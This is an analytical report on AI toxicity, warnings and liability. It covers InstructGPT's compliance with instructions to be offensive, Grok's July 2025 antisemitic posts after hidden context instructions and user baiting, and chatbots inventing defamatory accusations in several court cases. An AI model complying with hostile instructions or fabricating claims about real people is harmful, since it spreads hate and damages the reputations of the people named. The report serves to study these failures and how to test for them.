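Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used 5,000 of the same prompts to find out what post-training had changed. They chose prompts spread evenly across the range of toxicity, so the average scores are higher than they would be for ordinary text. Each model continued the prompts three times: with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. The table gives the average toxicity scores for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters.

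| Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT was as toxic as GPT-3. Its labelers had rewarded helpful answers to requests, and a prompt that is only half a sentence contains no request, except perhaps to finish it. An instruction to be respectful lowered InstructGPT's toxicity score but didn't change GPT-3's. An instruction to be offensive raised both scores, but InstructGPT's rose about three times as much. With that instruction, the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored 0.512, nearly double the 0.261 of GPT-3 at the same size.

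Human raters judged the outputs for 1,729 prompts and confirmed the first two comparisons. They also rated every model, including the base model, as less toxic than they would have expected from the prompt.

InstructGPT's model card warned that the model tends to follow even harmful instructions. This tendency was partly deliberate, because OpenAI told its labelers during training to put helpfulness to the user first and left the question of when to refuse for later work. For developers, this means the instructions in a product's context can matter more than the choice between a base model and an assistant.

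### Grok in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. When X users tag Grok in a post, it replies publicly, and its context includes the earlier posts. Like most chatbots, it also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company that users normally don't see.

On July 4, 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Within days, xAI added lines to the system prompt telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, and to assume that media viewpoints were biased. Fortune (2025) dates this change to July 7.

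The offensive posts spread on Tuesday. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot, accused her of celebrating children's deaths in the recent Texas floods, and made an insinuation about her Jewish surname. When users asked what it meant, it replied with antisemitic stereotypes. The accusation was also false, since the video in the screenshot appeared to date from 2021 or earlier and the account Grok tagged seemed to belong to somebody else. A user in another thread, under a post by the founder of a far-right network, asked a leading question about Jews, and Grok's answer praised Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts then pushed it to produce worse replies. xAI switched off Grok's replies on X that afternoon, and the next day Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

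xAI's statement of July 12, 2025 blames a different change from the one reporters had noticed. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to software that feeds the chatbot had started adding an old set of instructions to its context. It remained active for 16 hours. xAI says it removed and varied the instructions one at a time to see which ones caused the behaviour, and it identified three:

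- to tell it like it is, without fear of offending people who are politically correct
- to understand "the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect that in the reply
- to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging

The second of these would have an assistant do what a base model does anyway. xAI said the instructions led Grok to match earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused. InstructGPT's results make this plausible, because a model trained to follow instructions tends to follow an instruction to copy a hostile tone.

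Continuing the context can't be the whole explanation. *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (Engadget, 2025) notes that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts* (Ha, 2025) reports that the historian Angus Johnston called xAI's account "easily falsified", because Grok initiated one of the most widely shared examples in a thread with no earlier bigoted post. His objection refutes the claim that Grok was only echoing users. It is weaker against an explanation based on the first instruction on xAI's list, which could have encouraged offensive remarks in any thread.

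The public change to the system prompt may also have contributed. It came at almost the same time as the old instructions and encouraged similar behaviour. xAI removed the line about political incorrectness on Tuesday, before it published its explanation. Only xAI could test the instructions separately, and it did not publish the results.

xAI deleted the old instructions, replayed the threads that had set off the posts to check that the problem was gone, and added monitoring and checks before release. It said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. If so, the model could always have written such posts, and a few lines of text determined whether it did. xAI also said that it routinely tests Grok's system prompt against the range of users found on X before a release. Those tests are of little use if other software later adds instructions to the context, so a developer needs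 to test the complete text that the model receives in the finished product.

The posts caused another failure a few days later. When asked for its surname, the new Grok 4 had none, so it searched the web, found the viral jokes about the name it had used for itself on July 8, and repeated that name. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation and shows its fix, another change to the system prompt. The offensive context came from a search tool, in response to a harmless question from the user.

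Microsoft's chatbot Tay failed this way in public before Grok did. In 2016, Twitter users baited Tay into praising Hitler within 24 hours of its release.

### Continuation tests in 2026

Post-training now does more to prevent offensive continuations than it did for InstructGPT. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The base versions tended to respond to offensive text with more offensive text, with toxicity probabilities that sometimes exceeded 98%. Post-training lowered these probabilities, in some cases by over 30%, but not to zero.

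Post-trained models hardly ever fail a narrower test, in which the automated scanner Garak gives a model part of an ethnic slur and checks whether it completes the word. AVID (2026), an organisation that catalogues weaknesses in AI systems, published results from this test. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b passed all 256 trials in March 2026. Models from Google, Mistral and Essential AI also passed all 256, and Liquid AI's model passed 255.

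A model that passes all 256 trials could still have a true failure rate of up to 1.2%, at 95% confidence and assuming the trials are independent. *GLaM* judged that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem for a product. It is also easy to train a model not to finish slurs, since the list of slurs is short. Grok's insinuation about a surname contained no slur, so a model could pass this test and still write something like it.

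*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) varies the instructions as well as the text. It gives models about 1,200 toxic prompts from the 2020 dataset under each of three system prompts: only continue the text, produce toxic content, or avoid toxic content even if the user asks for it. This comes closer to what went wrong with Grok, because it tests whether the company's instructions or the hostile text has more influence. It still uses the Perspective API, which has the weaknesses described above.

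*TriEval* (2026) replaces that scorer with a language model, which rates each answer from 0 to 1. A language model may be better at recognising a quotation or a dialect, but it makes its own errors. The test has only 30 prompts, all written by the researchers, and its published examples are direct requests, such as asking for a message that tells someone they are worthless. A model that refuses such requests may still continue a long, hostile thread in the same tone.

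A developer whose product replies to public posts can test it more realistically by running real hostile threads through the finished product, including its instructions and search results. The rarer the failure has to be, the more replies the test needs. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one reply in 10,000 is offensive, the developer would need about 30,000 replies with no failures and a reliable way to judge each one.

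## Whether warnings change what people do

Some warnings appear in a model's answers, such as a reminder in a medical answer that an AI is not a doctor. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) counted these reminders in the answers of models released from 2022 to 2025 and found that they had become rare. How much that matters depends on whether warnings change what people do.

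### The count of medical disclaimers

Sharma and colleagues collected 500 medical questions that people often type into search engines, 100 each on emergencies, medication safety, mental health, test results, and symptoms and treatment. They added 500 each of mammograms, chest X-rays and skin images, with prompts such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" In early 2025 they sent each question and image three times, through the API, to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. DeepSeek's models received only the questions. The researchers counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it included a statement that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

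On the written questions, the disclaimer rate fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included a disclaimer in 81% of its answers on mental health but in only 0.3% of those on medication safety, such as whether two drugs were safe together.

For images, the paper reports that the rate of disclaimers fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. The second figure doesn't fit the paper's results for individual models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them for 3% of skin images and for no other type of image. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them for 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin images, so the unweighted average over the four models is about 10%.

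The models that interpreted images more accurately also gave fewer disclaimers (the correlation was −0.64). The correlation was clearest for mammograms and could be due to chance for the other two kinds of image. It doesn't show that better answers led to fewer disclaimers, because newer models tend to be more accurate and may have changed in many other ways. Sharma and colleagues did not report this comparison for the written questions.

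They see the decline as the loss of a safeguard, because users may mistake a fluent answer for a doctor's opinion. They recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. But the missing disclaimers may have been mostly boilerplate. The count also excluded advice to see a doctor, which is arguably more useful to a patient than a statement about what the model is.

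In July 2025, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues gave four models 227 real questions from patients with undiagnosed symptoms (*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, 2026). Of the 908 answers, 97% still advised seeing a professional, at least if the symptoms got worse. Grok 3, which gave no disclaimers in the earlier study, told patients to see a doctor in 89% of its answers. The models also gave stronger advice in more urgent cases, though not reliably. GPT-4o told 38 of the 40 most urgent patients to see a doctor, but told at most 21 of them to do so urgently.

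The two studies used different questions, and other counts suggest that the choice of questions greatly affects how often disclaimers appear. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 97% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy, under a definition close to Sharma's. In Sharma's tests, GPT-4o's rate on mammograms never exceeded 12%. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested newer models on back pain. ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 included disclaimers in at least 84% of their answers to written questions, but in none of their answers to five questions with images. These results vary so much that it is hard to say how far medical disclaimers have declined overall.

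Disclaimers are also a poor guide to which answers are dangerous. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten invented cases of eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, there was almost no relation between how often the answers to a case contained a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful.

### Trusting less and judging better

Researchers call accepting a wrong answer from a model over-reliance, and rejecting a right one under-reliance. A warning that makes people more suspicious of every answer reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance.

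Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a user who can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones accepts 80% of each. The user accepts 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones. If a warning lowers the acceptance rate to 60%, the user accepts 54 right answers and 6 wrong ones. The warning avoids two errors, but the user also rejects 18 more right answers. That may be worthwhile for doses of medicine, where the user can ask a pharmacist instead, but hardly for film recommendations. A user with better judgement would reject more of the wrong answers while still accepting most of the right ones.

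*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found the same trade-off among people searching for information with a chatbot. Those who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot's first answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

### Answers that express doubt

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested warnings inside individual answers. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. One group had no AI answers. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. The first of these groups saw plain answers. For the second, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for the third, half began with an impersonal version such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

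The group shown plain answers got 64% of the questions right. The first-person phrase raised this to 73%. The impersonal phrase raised it to 68%, but that gain could be due to chance. People without the AI did best, at 74%, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

The next table shows how often people's final answers agreed with the AI's. The figures for cases where the AI was wrong follow from the published accuracy rates, because anyone who also got a yes-or-no question wrong must have given the same answer as the AI.

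| What the group saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers only | 89% | 67% |
| First-person group, answers without the phrase | 92% | 56% |
| First-person group, answers with it | 89% | 48% |
| Impersonal group, answers without the phrase | 95% | 67% |
| Impersonal group, answers with it | 83% | 52% |
| No AI answers | 78% | 35% |

The first-person phrase lowered agreement with wrong answers by about 8 percentage points and with right answers by 3, so it improved judgement somewhat. Even with the phrase, people were far more likely to give the wrong answer than if they had not seen the AI's answer. These figures are rough because Kim and colleagues did not plan this breakdown in advance and each column covers only four questions.

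The benefit also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate system, adding the first-person phrase to random answers would reduce people's accuracy once the system was right more than about 74% of the time, or about 57% for the impersonal phrase. A provider of an accurate model therefore gains little from expressing doubt unless the doubt appears mainly on wrong answers, which requires good calibration. The phrase also made people less willing to use the system again, which gives companies a commercial reason to leave it out.

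Small changes in an AI's wording can greatly affect whether people rely on its answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people saw an AI's answer to a trivia question and could either rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on it 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of the time with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". All the published rates are multiples of 4%, so each probably comes from about 25 responses, but the gap between the lowest and highest rates is far too large to be due to chance.

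### A standing disclaimer and two alternatives

A fixed disclaimer under every answer is much easier to add than a phrase that depends on the model's confidence. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared such a disclaimer with two other methods in an experiment with 400 people. Each participant answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was equally likely to be right or wrong.

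One group saw the advice as GPT-4o had written it. The second saw the same advice followed by "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem", with an explanation that the model might not know the full context. For the third, the researchers highlighted words that GPT-4o had given a low probability. The fourth saw an argument that supported an answer without stating it. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

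| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 66% | 56% |
| With the disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting reduced the use of wrong advice more than the disclaimer did, but it may also have reduced the use of right advice. Only the disclaimer clearly widened the gap between the use of right and wrong advice. It was also the only method after which people who followed wrong advice gained less confidence than people who followed right advice.

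This is the best result for a general warning in any of these experiments, but it may not hold up. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and Bo and colleagues made 36 comparisons of this kind. Final accuracy on the logic questions didn't differ clearly between the groups. The same participants estimated the number of chickpeas and jellybeans in glass jars, and the disclaimer didn't clearly improve their judgement. It reduced the share who fully adopted bad estimates from 32% to 21%, while the share who fully adopted good ones went from 47% to 39%, which looks more like lower trust in general.

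Participants also saw the disclaimer at most four times. Bo and colleagues point out that people learn to ignore warnings that keep appearing, so someone who has seen the same disclaimer attached to a thousand answers may react much less.

### General and specific warnings

Later studies are less encouraging about general warnings. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed this research in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures tested. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues (2026), medical students who saw the standard line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice about as often as students who saw no warning. In a 2025 study by Spearing and colleagues, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not clearly reduce the influence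 of the false claims they then read.

Some evidence also supports disclaimers. Reis and colleagues cite *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional. But they also cite *Always Check Important Information!*, which reports three experiments with AI-written science texts, as evidence that disclaimers alone may have very little effect.

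People are poor judges of whether a disclaimer has influenced them. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate from 1 to 5 how much disclaimers influenced their opinion of short advisory texts. The average rating was 3.26 for texts with a prominent banner at the top and 3.12 for texts with no disclaimer. The study was small and did not measure behaviour, but it is a good reason to distrust surveys in which users say that warnings make them careful.

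More specific information seems to help more. Blanchard and colleagues report that in a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors and rely on it appropriately in three kinds of task. Links to sources, which make answers easier to check, also reduced reliance on wrong answers in a 2025 experiment. In the same experiment, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. An explanation can make an answer seem complete without making it easier to check.

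These findings strengthen the case for providers to publish error rates by language or task, which would also show people where a model fails. General statements that a model may be inaccurate resemble the warnings that had the least effect in the experiments.

People can also fail to benefit from a model that can give the right answer. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their usual resources. Much of this loss arose in the exchange between person and model, which a warning to be careful would not fix.

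### Checking in ordinary use

Google tells readers of its AI Overviews to double-check them, but Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) shows that readers rarely follow the links they could use to check. Pew used the browsing records of 900 American adults who had agreed to share them. In March 2025 these adults made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary, and they ended their browsing session in 26%, compared with 16%.

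The 1% is hard to reconcile with the idea that users routinely check the sources, but these figures don't measure over-reliance directly. Pew did not check whether the summaries were right, many searches are too trivial to be worth checking, and some people may have checked a summary by running another search. The summaries also may not explain the whole difference in clicks, since Google shows them more often for long searches and questions.

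Participants in experiments behave very differently from ordinary users. In Kim's study, those who saw AI answers clicked on at least one source for about a third of the questions, and said they had read the sources for about two thirds. They were paid to answer difficult medical questions and knew researchers would look at the results. Even these careful participants agreed with about half of the wrong answers that came with an expression of doubt, so ordinary users in a hurry may well do worse.

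### What this means for developers

All of these experiments tested users, and their results may not apply to developers reading a model card. A user typically spends a few seconds deciding whether to believe one answer, while a developer can spend days on a decision that affects every later user. A developer can also respond to a warning by testing unusual inputs or changing the design, so a warning that has no effect on users could still be useful to developers. Measuring this would require a different experiment, such as giving teams of developers different model cards and comparing the tests they run and the warnings they put in their products.

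Developers who want a warning in their product cannot count on the model to supply it. In Sharma's tests, which used the API as developers do, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no medical disclaimers. OpenAI no longer requires medical products to mention the limits of AI, but it still advises developers to give customers realistic expectations.

Microsoft tells developers that measures against over-reliance can backfire and that they should test them with the product's actual users. The test has to record separately how users respond to right and wrong answers, and it has to be fairly large. Suppose a developer shows a disclaimer to half the users, and it has the same effect as in Bo's logic task, where the share of people following wrong advice fell from 56% to 44%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, the developer needs about 270 wrong answers in each group. If the model is wrong 5% of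 the time, each group needs about 5,400 answers, which someone has to check to find the wrong ones.

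## Whether warnings shift legal responsibility

A warning that few users act on may still protect the company that gives it from liability. OpenAI and Google have both been sued over false statements their models made about real people, and both defended themselves by citing what users knew or had been told about AI's mistakes. In 2025 a court in Georgia gave considerable weight to OpenAI's disclaimers. A year later a court in Munich rejected Google's argument that users know they should check AI answers.

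### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters is an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. According to Inforrm, a blog on media law, several attempts failed before ChatGPT invented a summary that linked Walters to embezzlement.

Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader. He sat on the foundation's board, had seen ChatGPT make things up before, and had seen OpenAI's warnings about it. He also knew that the lawsuit was too recent to be in the model's training data. Within 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was false. Walters still sued OpenAI for defamation.

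On May 19, 2025, the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three independent grounds. The first was that the output was not defamatory. A statement can defame someone only if a reader could take it as fact, so the court asked how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken this one. Riehl himself had not believed it. The court concluded, in an order quoted on Eric Goldman's blog in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, that a user who knew of ChatGPT's "flat-out fictional responses" and had received repeated disclaimers would not have believed the output without trying to verify it.

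The second ground was fault. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would produce false statements. The court answered that such a rule would make OpenAI liable for every false output, however careful the company had been. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's expert described the company's efforts to reduce errors and warn users as industry-leading, and Walters did not rebut him.

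Finally, Walters had no claim to damages. He admitted that he had suffered no harm, and he could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

The disclaimers played a limited part in the outcome. The court considered them alongside Riehl's experience and his knowledge of the training cutoff on the first ground, and alongside OpenAI's technical work on actual malice. They had no bearing on the lack of evidence of negligence or the lack of damages. Since any one of the three grounds was enough, OpenAI would very probably have won without any disclaimers.

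Walters argued that adding disclaimers should not defeat a libel claim. As a general principle this is hard to dispute, because a newspaper could otherwise print "some of our stories are false" on every page and escape liability for any accusation. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), holding that putting "in my opinion" before a factual accusation does not by itself protect the writer. But the argument did not fit Walters's case, because the only reader of the accusation had noticed the warnings and acted on them. The order does not decide what happens when a reader overlooks the disclaimer, believes the accusation and passes it on. According to Eric Goldman's blog, no lawsuit of this kind could succeed if disclaimers alone were sufficient. Inforrm expects the court's assumption about reasonable users to become harder to defend as people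 come to trust AI more.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

The claimants in Munich were a publishing house and one of its subsidiaries. The publishing house sells the books and magazines of 12 imprints through an online shop called Verlagshaus24. When somebody typed the shop's name into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". On January 20, 2026, the AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious practices, lured customers into subscription traps and kept changing its name. An overview six days later made similar claims.

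Google's model had mixed up the publishers with other companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's article about a different business, which did not mention the publishers. The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on February 10 still produced much the same accusations.

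The court prohibited most of the statements and set a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) dates the ruling to June 12, but the official text (LG München I, 2026) is dated May 28. The ruling is a preliminary injunction, which a court can issue quickly and on less evidence than a full trial requires.

Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information, as a search engine does. Under German law, search engines have to act on a linked page only once somebody has pointed out an obvious violation, because they can't investigate strangers' websites and because the internet would be unusable without them. The judges found that neither reason applied to AI Overviews, since Google can compare a summary with the pages it is based on, and people can find things online without the summary. They treated the overview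 as Google's own statement because it answered the question in its own words and structure, and above all because Google's algorithms, which only Google controls, had produced claims that none of the linked pages made.

Google's lawyers also argued that sensible users see the links, understand where the information comes from, and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that this might be true, but held that a speaker is responsible for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with some research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. An overview is just as complete in itself, and the ones in this case contained no hint that they might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check. The judges added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if everybody had to check every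 link. The same reasoning could apply to many disclaimers, because a company that advertises quick answers can't easily maintain that nobody should rely on them.

The judges mentioned a menu icon that opened a box with further explanations, but no reminder to double-check like the one American reporters saw below AI Overviews. A prominent reminder might have weakened the judges' point that readers had no reason to check, but it would not have answered their main point, that speakers remain responsible for a false statement even if readers can check it.

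Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). By early December 2026 there was no report of a decision on an appeal, so the ruling stands, but a higher court may still overturn it.

Another German court, the regional court in Aachen, has already followed it in an order of September 24, which Pfitzer (2026) describes in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*. Google's AI Mode, which answers searches at greater length, had told users that a senior doctor had a criminal conviction and had been suspended from his job. Both facts were true of another former professor. The doctor complained twice, and Google declined to act. The court remarked that Google could have put his objections to its own AI, which would have concluded that the statements were false. The court may be too optimistic about what a model can verify,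 but Google could also have had a person check the sources.

Claimants don't always win in Germany. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court refused to block an AI overview about penis enlargement surgery. According to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit*, the judges found that the text was not false when read as a whole.

### Companies that answer for their own chatbots

Unlike Google, most developers put somebody else's model, or a chatbot built by a contractor, on their own website to deal with their customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered who is responsible for such a chatbot.

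Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was flying after his grandmother's death, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to the page that explained this. Air Canada refused to give Moffatt the reduced fare. It argued before a tribunal that he could have found the correct information on its website, and that it was not liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took the second argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this a remarkable submission. He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers had no duty to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88, plus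 interest and fees.

The legal claim was negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that he had relied on the answer and lost money. The airline also referred to its contract terms but never supplied them, so the tribunal did not decide whether a well-drafted exclusion would have helped. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

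A higher court in Hamm, in western Germany, reached a similar result in 2026, in a judgment published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW. The case concerned a cosmetic clinic run by two doctors who call themselves Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When asked whether they were specialists in plastic surgery, the clinic's chatbot said yes and offered an appointment. Neither doctor had any specialist qualification. When asked for their exact titles, the chatbot named two specialisms that do not exist.

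The clinic argued in its defence that the chatbot worked autonomously on statistical probabilities, that nobody could establish which input or gap in training had caused the answers, and that the contractor had given it only the clinic's own web pages, which contained no such statement. It also argued that the answers could not mislead anyone commercially, because the public knows that AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' profiles as well. The court upheld the claim against the clinic in full but allowed a further appeal.

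The judges concluded that the clinic had enough control over the chatbot to be responsible for it, because the clinic had fixed the problem after the complaint. It had instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and had added a filter that removed the word from answers. The reasoning is persuasive for this error, since a filter for one word is easy to build, but less so for errors that nobody has noticed yet. A firm that fixes its chatbot promptly may also feel that the court used the repair against it. But if the chatbot's autonomy were a defence, a firm could escape responsibility for advertising by letting a model write it.

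### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative American activist, complained publicly in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard had falsely linked him to a white supremacist. He complained again in 2024 and wrote to Google twice in the summer of 2025. He then listed 22 false statements that Google's AI made about him between August and October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and a criminal record. Google does not claim that any of them is true.

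In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Google asked a Delaware court to dismiss the case before any evidence was collected. It argued, among other things, that warnings about accuracy would stop a reasonable person from relying on the answers and that they counted against actual malice. The judge refused on July 24, 2026 (Adams, 2026). She could not tell how prominent the warnings had been, what they had said, or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. She declined to accept Google's account of them without evidence and left the issue for later in the case.

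She also explained why *Walters* did not help Google. The Georgia court ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, when it knew exactly what Riehl had seen and thought. Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. Starbuck also alleges that Google knew about the problem before the 22 statements appeared and did nothing. Google cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of deliberate falsehood.

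Some of Starbuck's allegations are weak. Google's AI produced both his figure of 2,843,917 people who received false statements about him and the "admission" that Google had engineered it to harm political opponents. A model normally has no access to records of other people's conversations or to its developers' intentions, so both answers are probably as invented as the accusations. Adams accepted the allegations only because a Delaware court must treat a claimant's allegations as true at this stage if they are at all possible. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You* (2026), a discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, calls the state's rules on this unusually permissive. For the purposes of the motion, Google also did not dispute that an AI's output can be defamatory. The decision therefore does not settle whether disclaimers work, but it means that Google will have to produce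 evidence about them.

### Why the outcomes differ

| Case | Who read the false statement | Warning or means of checking | What the claimant wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters | one journalist, who did not believe it | repeated disclaimers that he had seen | damages | lost |
| Munich publishers | people who searched for the shop and "scam" | links, but no warning in the overview | an order to stop | mostly won |
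| Moffatt | the customer, who relied on it | a link to the correct policy | compensation | won |
| Clinic in Hamm | visitors to the clinic's website | the doctors' accurate profiles | an order to stop | won, further appeal allowed |
| Starbuck | unknown | disclaimers not yet in evidence | damages | continues |

The type of claim probably explains most of the difference between the Georgia and Munich outcomes. The publishers wanted Google to stop, and German law can require this of anyone who causes an infringement, even if they weren't careless. Walters wanted money, so he had to prove fault and have a basis for damages, and he failed on both. Without those two requirements, only one of the three grounds against him would have remained.

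The remaining ground depended on Riehl. The Georgia court asked how a reasonable person with his knowledge would understand the text, while the Munich judges asked how an unbiased, reasonable member of the public would. A disclaimer has more effect under the Georgia approach, because a company may be able to show that a particular person saw it, than when a false statement reaches thousands of people, most of whom read it for a few seconds.

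Where the warning appears matters for the same reason. Riehl saw OpenAI's disclaimers while using ChatGPT. Google and Air Canada relied on links, which show readers where to look but not that the answer may be wrong. Companies would learn most from a ruling on a clear warning placed directly beside a false statement that ordinary readers believed, but no court in these cases has yet issued one.

The two legal systems also distribute the burden of proof differently. In Munich, Google had to prove the truth of most of the damaging factual claims, and customer reviews by unknown people were not enough. An American public figure has to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. An American court would therefore be unlikely to give Starbuck what the publishers got on similar evidence.

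Complaints may matter as much as warnings. Walters never asked for a retraction. The publishers, the doctor in Aachen and Starbuck all told Google about the errors, and in each case this counted against the company or still may. Because the publishers had complained, LG München I did not decide whether Google had to check an overview before anyone complained. A general disclaimer warns users that some answers are false, but after a complaint the company knows which one. Pfitzer therefore advises firms that offer AI answers to set up a working process for checking and deleting them.

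Any disclaimer also offers limited protection in a defamation case, because it addresses the user, while the person harmed is someone else, who has usually not seen the warning and has certainly not agreed to it. Moffatt, however, was both the reader and the person harmed, so a clear statement that only the written policy was binding might have helped Air Canada more than any argument it made.

### Contracts between providers and developers

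Developers agree to the provider's terms, which shift more responsibility than any disclaimer shown below an answer. Under Anthropic's mid-2025 commercial terms, the service is supplied "as is", and the customer is responsible for judging whether outputs suit its purpose and whether a person should review them first. The customer must also tell its own users not to rely on factual statements in outputs without checking them. OpenAI no longer requires such notices, even in medical products, so a developer who switches providers may gain or lose a duty to warn.

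OpenAI's business terms of the same period gave one substantive warranty, that the service would conform in all material respects to its documentation. The warranty covers only what the documentation specifies, so vague warnings also have commercial value for the provider. A developer could enforce a documented error rate of 3% for Spanish, but would have almost nothing to enforce if the documentation stated only that the model may produce inaccurate text, because inaccurate answers would then conform to it.

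Both companies capped their liability, with some exceptions, at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, and excluded indirect losses such as lost profits. A developer who pays $30,000 a year for a model and owes a client $400,000 because of a wrong answer could recover at most $30,000, and only after proving a breach of contract. Both companies also promised to defend customers against certain copyright claims over outputs, but made no comparable promise about false outputs. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms.

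Courts in the United States generally enforce such caps between businesses. German courts are stricter about standard terms and do not let a company use them to exclude liability for gross negligence, even towards another business. Under either approach, a cap in OpenAI's contract with a developer doesn't reduce what the developer owes to a person its product has injured or defamed.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

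European law invalidates certain exclusions of liability for physical injuries and some other harms. Directive 2024/2853, which member states must write into national law, replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. As under the old law, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

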